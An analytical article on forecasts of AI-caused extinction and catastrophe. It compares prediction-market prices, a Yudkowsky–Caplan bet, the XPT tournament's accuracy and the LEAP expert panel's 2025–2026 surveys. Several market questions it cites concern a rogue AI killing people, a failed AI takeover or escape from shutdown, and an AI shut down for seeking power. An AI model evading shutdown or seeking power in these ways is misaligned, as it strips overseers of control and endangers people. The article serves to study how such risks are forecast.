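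The first problem makes extinction prices too low, and the second lets overly high prices persist, so adding a fixed amount can't correct for both. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* made both points about Manifold and concluded that such markets "trade more like opinion polls". A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called them "mana-weighted polls", because people who stake more have more influence on the result.

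In a June 2022 comment on Astral Codex Ten, someone who apparently worked for Manifold acknowledged that long-range markets can be inaccurate because it isn't worth locking up money for ten years. The commenter mentioned loans to traders as a possible remedy.

### Cancelling the market before the deadline

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers extinction from AI highly likely, designed a market that avoids the payoff problem. The market is on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but Yudkowsky is due to cancel it in 2027, and traders will then get their mana back. Until then, profits and losses count towards their wealth on the site. Someone who buys "yes" at 13% can therefore profit before any extinction by selling at 20% if other people become more worried.

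Traders on Yudkowsky's market are therefore betting on how the price will move. The drawback is that no real outcome ever corrects the price. Traders on an ordinary market can ignore what others think and still get paid if they turn out to be right. Here, a trader who is sure the risk is 1% gains by betting on "no" only if others move towards that view before the market is cancelled.

In early 2025 the market stood at 13%. An ordinary market by the user Martin Randall, with a similar question and the same deadline, stood at 5%.

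The 13% figure is arguably closer to the truth. Randall's market gives people who expect extinction no reason to buy, so its price should be too low. Yudkowsky's market may also attract more people who work on AI safety and know the subject well. But people who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to find that market, and its price could just reflect their pessimism. The lower price could also be too high. In early 2025, buying "no" at 95 cents and waiting until 2030 would have earned about 1% a year, too little to attract many sceptics.

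Traders had a similar argument in the comments on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, apparently in 2023. One of them, jack, defended 14% as high but not absurd, and multiplied five forecasts taken from Metaculus:

- a 50% chance of weak AGI by the start of 2027
- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that
- a 50% chance that the transition goes badly
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people
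- a 40% chance that the survivors then die out

The product is 3.6%. Jack thought the true figure was much higher because these events tend to occur together. For example, if weak AGI comes early, superintelligence probably will too. Jack's opponent, RossTaylor, wanted to see a plausible mechanism by which AI could kill everyone and doubted that superintelligence would provide one within seven years.

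The lower price is closer to other groups' forecasts, though still far above them. The AI experts in the XPT gave a median of 0.02% for AI extinction by 2030, and Metaculus users gave 2% for a deadline of 2100. A 13% probability is defensible only if nearly everyone who answered those questions was badly wrong or Manifold's traders knew something they did not, and the market's design provides no evidence for either.

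### Prices for later deadlines

| AI wipes out humanity | Date of price | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | January 2025 | 1% |
| Before 2030, ordinary market | January 2025 | 4% |
| | Early 2025 | 5% |
| Before 2030, cancelled in 2027 | Early 2025 | 13% |
| Before 2060, 2080, 2100 or 2150 (four markets) | Early 2025 | 12–13% |
| Before 2100 | June 2026 | 14% |
| If superintelligence arrives by 2030 | Early 2025 | 32% |

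The two January prices come from a list of related markets on Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025*. The list omits the markets' creators, but the 4% price is probably for Randall's market.

Taken literally, the prices for 2060 to 2150 mean that AI is almost certain not to wipe out humanity in that period. Some traders may believe that the danger will have passed by 2060. But if 13% were also right for 2030, there would be no risk at all from 2030 to 2150, which hardly anybody believes. More likely, traders on all these markets enter their general level of worry and pay little attention to the date. The user Nick Allen has opened more markets for 2200, 2300 and so on up to 3000, but few people have traded on them.

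The market that assumes superintelligence by 2030 copies Yudkowsky's design and also closes before its deadline. Its price of 32% is more than twice the 13% on Yudkowsky's market, as one would expect if much of the uncertainty is about whether superintelligence will arrive. If both prices refer to the same period, and only a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, dividing 13 by 32 gives an implied 41% chance of superintelligence by 2030. Using Randall's 5% instead of the 13% gives 16%.

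Prices for the same deadline have barely moved. The 2100 market rose from 12 or 13% in early 2025 to 14% in June 2026, assuming both prices are from the same market, as they probably are. The price for 2030 was 4% in January 2025 and 5% soon afterwards. Both rises are so small that a few bets could explain them. These prices can't show what happened during 2024, or how traders reacted when Metaculus users brought their AGI date forward again in late 2026.

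### Smaller disasters

Because Manifold can still pay winners after a disaster that leaves most people alive, the user Scrooge McDuck opened a series of markets on how many people AI will kill before 2029. Plagues, wars and financial crises roughly follow a power law, in which small disasters are common and very large ones are rare but disproportionately destructive. Prices for a thousand deaths, ten thousand and so on would show how quickly traders think the probability falls as the death toll rises. They would also test the view of some pessimists that AI will cause a few minor accidents and then kill everybody at once.

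| Disaster | Deadline | Date of price | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 1,000 people | Before 2029 | Early 2025 | 55% |
| AI kills at least 10,000 people | Before 2029 | Early 2025 | 56% |
| AI causes a million deaths or $100 billion of damage | Before 2030 | Early 2025 | 32% |
| AI causes a million deaths or $1 trillion of damage | Before 2070 | Early 2025 | 44% |
| AI kills over 5% of humanity within three months | Before 2030 | March 2025 | 5% |
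| A rogue AI kills at least a million people | Before 2030 | February 2026 | 3% |
| A failed AI takeover or escape from shutdown kills over 100 | Before 2050 | June 2026 | 27% |

The last price, from Accrue's *Markets by Daniel Eth*, had 54 traders behind it. Several of the others had fewer than 15.

The rules explain some of the differences. Scrooge McDuck's markets count only deaths from an AI that acts maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, and exclude cases where it follows an authorised person's orders. The $100 billion market also counts deliberate misuse by people, and economic damage alone is enough. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's model became popular in early 2025, technology shares lost around $1 trillion in value. The two damage markets' rules did not explicitly exclude such losses, though their creators probably had more direct harm in mind.

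It can also be unclear which deaths count. One trader asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen. Scrooge McDuck had not decided, but said the answer would depend partly on how much the AI had contributed and whether staff had made an obvious mistake.

Markets on very large disasters still have part of the payoff problem. Yudkowsky commented on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. Traders can collect only if AI kills at least about 400 million people and Manifold keeps running. The market's 5% price may therefore leave out most of the risk that its seven traders saw.

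#### Prices that contradict each other

Traders rated at least 10,000 deaths from AI one percentage point more likely than at least 1,000. That error is trivial, but others are larger. In the debate about extinction before 2030, jack noted that the market on extinction from any cause was trading below the one on extinction from AI, even though the first includes the second.

Another example comes from FRI's Conditional Trees questions. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* gives the probability that AI will reduce the population to below 5,000 before 2100, depending on whether various other events happen. The price was 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030, and 5% if it doesn't. It was 45% if people shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050, and 13% if they don't. The overall probability therefore has to lie between 5% and 13%, and also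 between 13% and 45%. Only 13% fits both ranges, and only if revenue is certain to double and the shutdown is certain not to happen. Only two people had traded.

Sometimes nobody corrects such prices for months. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* had eight traders, who put the chance at 3% before 2030 and 78% before 2100. Its prices and trading volume were the same in February 2026 as in June 2025, so nobody had traded for eight months.

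Where people do trade, small bets can move the price a long way. Manifold's market *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had OpenAI at 48% in May 2026, up from 24% in April. Users had traded only 50 mana in between, a twentieth of what each new user gets free. The probabilities of the thirteen options added up to 365%, although the main rule awards the market to the developer of the AI most responsible for the extinction.

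### Bets with real money

Real money would give traders a stronger reason to correct mistakes. Several AI contracts on real-money exchanges concern the business side of the industry. By November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had drawn about $319,000 in trades. In October, Polymarket traders put the chance of the "AI bubble" bursting by the end of the year at 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Manifold's play-money market *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* links to a real-money version on another exchange. None of these markets is comparable to one on human extinction from AI, since a company can lose most of its value without anyone being hurt.

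Real money would not solve the payoff problem, but two people can avoid it by paying the pessimist first. Econlib (2017) published the terms of one such bet between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start of 2017, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky has the use of the money in the meantime, so he benefits even if the world ends. The world does not count as ended if "biological humans" are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

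If Caplan wins, his money doubles in real terms over thirteen years, a return of about 5.5% a year. If he could have earned 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to $129, and the bet would favor him if the risk was below about 35% and Yudkowsky if it was above. If he could only have matched inflation elsewhere, the threshold would be 50%. The terms therefore don't give a precise probability even for these two people, and Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay.

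Traders can also bet on opinions, with a poll settling the bet. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* will pay according to the risk of extinction or worse before 2075 that experts in 2100 think people should have assigned in 2023. It stood at 36% in January 2025 and 38% that September. The market pays only if humanity survives, in which case experts may be inclined to think the danger was small, and traders still have to wait until 2100.

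### A bet on the next ESPAI median

Traders who bet on the results of a completed opinion survey have less time to wait than those who bet on extinction itself. In 2024, a user called DismalScientist opened a Manifold market titled *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. It pays "yes" if the median researcher in the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) puts the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) above 5%, which was the median in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

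| Date in 2026 | Price |
|---|---|
| Before 8 March | 80% |
| 8 March | 64% |
| Later in March | 56% |
| About 24 March | 60% |
| 9 May | 69% |

The number of traders rose from 29, when Manifold showed 64%, to 49 in May.

Traders posted arguments only for "no", all from accounts marked with a robot icon, which are presumably automated. One argument was that the "next" survey meant the 2023 round, so "no" had already won. Another was that 5% is a "Schelling point", an answer people converge on without consulting each other, and that it had survived the release of much stronger models. The account that argued this still gave "yes" about a 55% chance if the 2024 survey was the one that counted. A later commenter argued that only a near-disaster or a dramatic jump in capabilities would raise the median, and that neither had happened. That argument doesn't apply to the 2024 survey, because later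 events can't change answers that researchers have already given.

On 25 March 2026 DismalScientist settled the first argument by choosing the 2024 survey and promising to extend the deadline until AI Impacts publishes it. This removed one way for the market to resolve "no", which probably explains much of the rise from 56% to 69%. If traders' views of the 2024 survey had not changed, that rise would mean they had previously put the chance that the 2023 results would count at about one in five.

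The 69% looks too high. Since few people choose a number between 5 and 10%, a "yes" probably requires about half of the respondents to answer 10% or more. That share would have to rise by around ten percentage points in a year, which is possible, because it fell by as much between 2022 and 2023.

By 9 May the market's closing date had moved from 1 April 2026 to 2027. Trading up to May totalled about 3,300 mana, so a small bet could probably move the price. By November, trading in the market on Anthropic's value had reached a thousand times that amount.

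## How the 2022 tournament's short-term AI forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast about extinction by 2100, but the XPT also included questions with much earlier deadlines. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and that September the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so than domain experts.

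### How to read the accuracy scores

Scoring rules for forecasts compare the probability someone gave with what happened, and penalise confident mistakes most. Under the best-known rule, the Brier score, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the squared difference between that number and the forecast. A 10% forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

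Raw penalties are hard to interpret because some questions are harder than others. FRI therefore reports differences in standard deviations, which measure a gap against the usual spread of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above the middle did better than about 84% of the others. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and chance could explain the difference. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

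Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Both rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

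The success of the no-change rule is a reason to interpret the overall scores cautiously. A forecaster who predicts every year that humanity will survive gets an excellent score in every year except the one in which it goes extinct.

### Four surprises in AI

The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
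|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. Because scores on these tests can take many values, the percentages are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters' median date for this was 2035.

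Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one such result would be weak evidence against a forecast, but four are stronger evidence. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But the results were closely linked, because they all depended on the same advances in language models. If the least likely result guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The results therefore favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of between 4 and 65, probably nearer the lower end. FRI was also looking for surprises, so these four results may make both groups look worse than a full list of AI questions would.

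Other contests from the same period had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. The actual score on the MATH benchmark was at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. Superforecasters recruited through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Metaculus users and Steinhardt did best. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' were still too low.

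The age of the XPT forecasts explains part of the error, since participants could not revise them after October 2022. Metaculus users could keep revising their answers to Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which asked for the top score by 2025. The final community prediction was 95% and the actual score was 94.8%, but by then forecasters only had to look up the latest results.

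Forecasts made about a year ahead are a fairer comparison. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked the median answers to a survey on what AI would achieve that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best actual score was 40.7%. The median forecasts were 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. So people who had recently seen what AI could do made much better forecasts, although their largest errors were still underestimates.

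### Where forecasters expected too much

Participants made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

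The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, which is probably one reason the two groups' overall scores were so close.

The overly hopeful hydrogen forecasts also complicate the case for trusting AI experts. AI experts may have forecast AI progress better because they understood AI better, or only because specialists expect rapid progress in their own field and AI happened to progress rapidly. The hydrogen forecasters were presumably mostly climate specialists, so their mistake doesn't count directly against the AI experts. But if AI specialists tend to overestimate the effects of their technology, including harmful ones, their risk estimates could be too high even though their estimates of progress were too low.

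### Did the more accurate forecasters see more risk?

FRI had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. It divided the participants into four groups, from least to most accurate, and compared their median estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

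The result makes a strong link unlikely, but a modest one could still exist. With between 100 and 170 people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.15 or 0.2 in either direction to be statistically significant. The accuracy scores are also noisy because they rest on 38 questions, many of them easy, and this noise pushes the measured correlation towards zero.

The tournament's short-term results weaken one argument for the lower estimates of AI risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that participants who were good at predicting other people's answers gave lower risk estimates, which might have meant that better forecasters are less worried. But when FRI could measure accuracy on real events, it did not find that more accurate participants gave lower estimates. On Metaculus, however, users with better records did give lower estimates.

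Accuracy on the AI questions alone might be more relevant than accuracy on all 38, because it would leave out unrelated topics such as hydrogen prices. However, a handful of questions that mostly depend on the same advances can't reliably separate good forecasters from lucky ones. The four surprises also lend only limited support to the most worried participants. Their extreme forecasts were only for the long term, so they had not predicted unusually fast progress in the following few years.

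*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that probabilities have no authority by themselves and can be mere guesses, although people tend to take a risk more seriously when it comes with a number. Policymakers who act on such a number must be able to explain its origin to the public. A strong forecasting record could have replaced part of that explanation, at least for readers willing to trust good forecasters. The XPT has not so far provided such a record for either group, so the credibility of both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% depends on the arguments behind them.

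### From underrated progress to underrated risk

Many people who worry about AI conclude that superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction this century were probably too low. They argue that the estimates were low because superforecasters thought powerful AI was a long way off, and that the benchmark results show superforecasters were wrong about the speed of progress.

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports the results of putting the tournament's forecasts into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train "transformative AI", roughly meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The tournament's median forecasts give around 2090, while Cotra's own median in 2022 was 2040. Most of the difference comes from how quickly the forecasters and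 Cotra expected computing to get cheaper and spending on the largest training runs to grow.

However, the effect on the estimated risk is limited. In the XPT's follow-up questionnaire, the median superforecaster's estimate would rise about fourfold, to 0.9%, if AGI by 2070 were nearly certain. That is still less than half of the AI experts' 2%.

In the same questionnaire, when no assumption was made about AGI, the experts' risk estimate was about nine times the superforecasters'. When everyone had to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, it was still six times as high, at 6% against 1%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what happens once AGI exists, which faster progress on benchmarks such as MATH does little to settle.

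The superforecasters' main defence is that predicting whether AI will kill everyone takes more than expertise in AI. The outcome depends on whether AI's goals conflict with ours, how soon people notice, how governments and armies respond, and how hard it is to reach the last survivors. People who build language models have no special knowledge of most of these factors. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, which are closer to some of these factors. Benchmark scores can also rise quickly while AI's effects outside the laboratory lag behind.

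The defence is weaker against a version of the argument that doesn't depend on dates. Superforecasters rely heavily on past trends and on how often similar things have happened. This method led them to expect slow progress in AI, and it also leads to a low estimate of extinction, because no technology has ever wiped out humanity. If the method failed on AI progress, it may also be failing on AI risk, because AI is unlike earlier technologies. Some critics say AI is better compared to the arrival of a new and more intelligent species, which would make a high estimate seem natural.

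But the benchmark results can't show which comparison is right. Relying on past trends also served forecasters well on most of the other questions, where the trend rule beat them. The misses are a good reason for superforecasters to raise their estimates, perhaps by the factor of four that earlier AGI would justify, and to be less sure of them, but they don't justify adopting the experts' figures.

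Superforecasters also seem to have learned from the experience. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

### No second round of extinction forecasts

FRI has not published new extinction forecasts from the XPT's participants since the tournament, so no like-for-like series shows whether seeing how AI developed has changed their views. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mentions plans for further tournaments.

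Nobody knows whether the 88 superforecasters behind the 0.38% median would now give a higher number. The closest evidence comes from the handful of sceptical superforecasters in the Conditional Trees study. Their average rose between 2023 and 2024, but probably in large part because FRI changed its method.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for early work on the dangers of AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Other questions cover the arrival of "advanced AI", US spending on computer research, and labor force participation in developed countries. FRI plans to use the answers to test again whether accurate forecasters see higher or lower long-term risk, this time with forecasts made up to eight years ahead.

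## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 and 2026

Since June 2025, FRI has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a newer and larger group than the XPT's, about AI roughly once a month. In spring 2026, the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5%. It was 10% assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, and 2% assuming slow progress. Most surveys ask about the danger of AI and the speed of its progress separately, so these answers are unusually direct evidence on whether forecasters connect the two.

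### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who had joined by the panel's launch. FRI wanted the sort of prominent people policymakers would consult about AI.

| Group | Members | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| Industry | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
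| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy | 119 | Think tanks and research groups such as Brookings and RAND |

About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Most of the public group had been especially engaged in earlier studies, and FRI weights their answers to match the US population.

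In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with 16 minutes for the ESPAI, and wrote an average of 92 words to explain a forecast. Participation has held up fairly well, with 277 experts, about four in five, replying in the second wave.

The four expert groups gave similar forecasts in those waves. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, somewhat more than the 20 or so expected by chance. The large policy group therefore probably doesn't distort the panel's forecasts of technology, but it could still affect answers about risk, which the early waves did not cover. FRI usually studies catastrophic risk in separate projects, where it can recruit people who know a particular danger well. It did not choose LEAP's members for that knowledge.

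### Slow and rapid progress

Many LEAP questions refer to three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that handles fairly standard tasks that people did in homes and factories in 2025. Robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help.

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. It writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer, develops new cures for cancer on its own and completes years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies between the slow and rapid ones.

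Murphy and colleagues summarise the slow scenario as a plateau close to current levels, which understates the advances in the full description. One reader put the chance of AI gaining even the "slow" abilities by the end of 2030 at less than one in 1,000. Progress since then has made that objection look weak, but the reader was right that the slow scenario assumes substantial advances. A risk estimate based on that scenario still allows for AI well ahead of what existed in 2025, and for further advances after 2030.

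### A vote share reported as a probability

In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, FRI asked panelists to forecast which scenario would come true. Because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario fits best, FRI made the answers scorable by asking what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one in December of that year. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

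The first version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues reported this as "a 23% chance of the world most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario. FRI's announcement of the results omitted the qualification "most closely".

A vote share differs from a probability. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. Another expert might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. That expert's best forecast of the vote share would be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%, almost exactly the published average.

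Two readers pointed out the error on an online forum in November 2025. FRI corrected the paper and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". It defended the question on the grounds that a forecast of a vote can be scored and that a panel's verdict may be more trustworthy than one stubborn member's. FRI added that the mistake had no large effect on the paper's main findings.

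The new wording describes the question accurately, but we can't tell from it which question people thought they were answering. They had to read three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder at the end of what FRI was asking for. At least one superforecaster admitted giving a plain probability. The 23% probably mixes the two quantities, and one of the critics suggested that FRI ask for both in future.

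Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters, made a related complaint about the fifth wave, published in February 2026. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it objected that FRI's short article left out nuances in the full report about when AI would beat superforecasters on FRI's own benchmark. The company has an interest in the result, but two complaints in four months are a reason to check the exact wording behind any LEAP headline.

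### Rising expectations of AI's impact

In the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, FRI asked panelists to forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

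The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered the same question in both years, so this comparison is better evidence of a change of mind than most in this field. The change was modest. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. Superforecasters moved furthest. The level they most often rated likeliest went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

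The scale measures how much AI will change the world, not whether the change will be good, so a higher expected level does not imply a higher estimate of risk. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

#### AGI around 2050

In the same wave, panelists forecast when AGI will arrive, again as judged by a panel vote. They gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this would happen if it does.

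FRI's threshold requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. If AI falls short in even one occupation, for whatever reason, the date at which the threshold is met is delayed.

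The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI comes, the experts' median arrival year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Both years assume that AGI arrives this century, so neither is the date by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not. With an 80% chance of arrival this century, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). For the experts, that is halfway between 2050 and 2065, around 2057.

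These dates are far later than the Metaculus forecast, which in June 2026 put AGI in February 2033. Metaculus's definition includes robotic skills, which LEAP's does not, but it requires success on four specific tests, while LEAP's requires superiority across every office job in the economy. The vote adds further delay because a majority of the panel has to recognize that AGI has arrived and say so. FRI has planned LEAP for only three years, so for most of the century, the vote is hypothetical.

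In the XPT, superforecasters expected "advanced AI" 14 years later than the AI experts did. In LEAP, superforecasters expect AGI three years earlier than the experts do. The definitions and the people differ between the two, but superforecasters are no longer more doubtful than experts that powerful AI is coming soon.

The AGI forecasts also make it harder to read the 23% for rapid progress as a probability. An AI that matches the best humans at mental and physical tasks should easily count as AGI, provided it is cheap enough, so the chance of AGI by 2039 should be at least as high as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the median expert's answers imply only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% × 25%). The comparison is a little unfair, since the 23% is a 2025 average, which a few high answers could have raised, and the 20% comes from 2026 medians. Even so, the AGI figure should be much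 higher, because it covers nine more years and an easier target.

### Early forecasts against events

Several of LEAP's forecasts have already met the events they were about, and in each case AI moved faster than the median expert expected.

The clearest case is in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from August and September 2025 on whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

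The experts correctly rated success as more likely than not, at 60%, but they had expected it much later. Their figures implied only a one in six chance that AI would succeed by 2027, given that it succeeded by 2040. In their written reasons, participants who gave low probabilities often argued that these problems need deep new concepts that existing kinds of AI could not supply, and several thought an entirely new design would be necessary. Those who gave high probabilities pointed to the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and argued that improved versions of existing models would be enough.

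Forecasters who took the question to require official recognition also had a good procedural reason to give a low probability for 2027, whatever they thought of AI. At least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award of the prize, so a proof published in November 2026 could not win before late 2028. In the one case so far, the wait was more than seven years.

A quarter of the experts had put the chance of such a proof by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter had put it at 10% or less. The proof is evidence that the first group forecasts better, since they had given it at least five times the probability, but a single event can't establish that.

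The other cases concern tests of AI models. In November and December 2025 panelists forecast the top score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast. But as a reader of the article noted, the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems, so the jump in the top score exaggerates the change in what AI as a whole could do.

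In the spring of 2026, panelists forecast progress on METR's measure of the longest software tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. The best model scored 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, within three weeks of the survey's opening and three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase panelists had expected by the end of the year.

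FRI chose which cases to highlight and may have favored surprising ones, but all three errors are in the same direction as those in the XPT. FRI plans to identify the panelists who are most accurate on questions like these and see what they believe about other topics. If the people who anticipated the pace of AI also gave higher estimates of catastrophe, that would be more informative than the XPT's comparison, because most of the resolved questions in the XPT had nothing to do with AI.

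### The catastrophe forecasts of May and June 2026

LEAP's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used the usual 10% threshold for a catastrophe and asked about catastrophes "directly caused" by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute published the experts' medians under slow and rapid progress in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the medians without any assumption about progress in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

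| Assumption about AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the experts' forecasts, rapid progress multiplies the risk of AI catastrophe by five over the longer periods and by about twelve up to 2030. Even if machines surpass the best humans at nearly everything by 2030, the median expert thinks catastrophe is unlikely, with a 1% chance by the end of that year and a 10% chance by 2100.

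Slow progress up to 2030 only postpones powerful AI, since the same panel gave AGI an 80% chance this century and expected it around 2050. Most experts who assume a slow start should still expect AGI to exist for decades before 2100, yet they put the risk by that year at a fifth of its level in the rapid scenario. They must think that AGI is much safer if it arrives later.

Their written explanations support this reading. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would become large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. But as with the Metaculus question on arrival dates, the answers could partly reflect correlation rather than causation.

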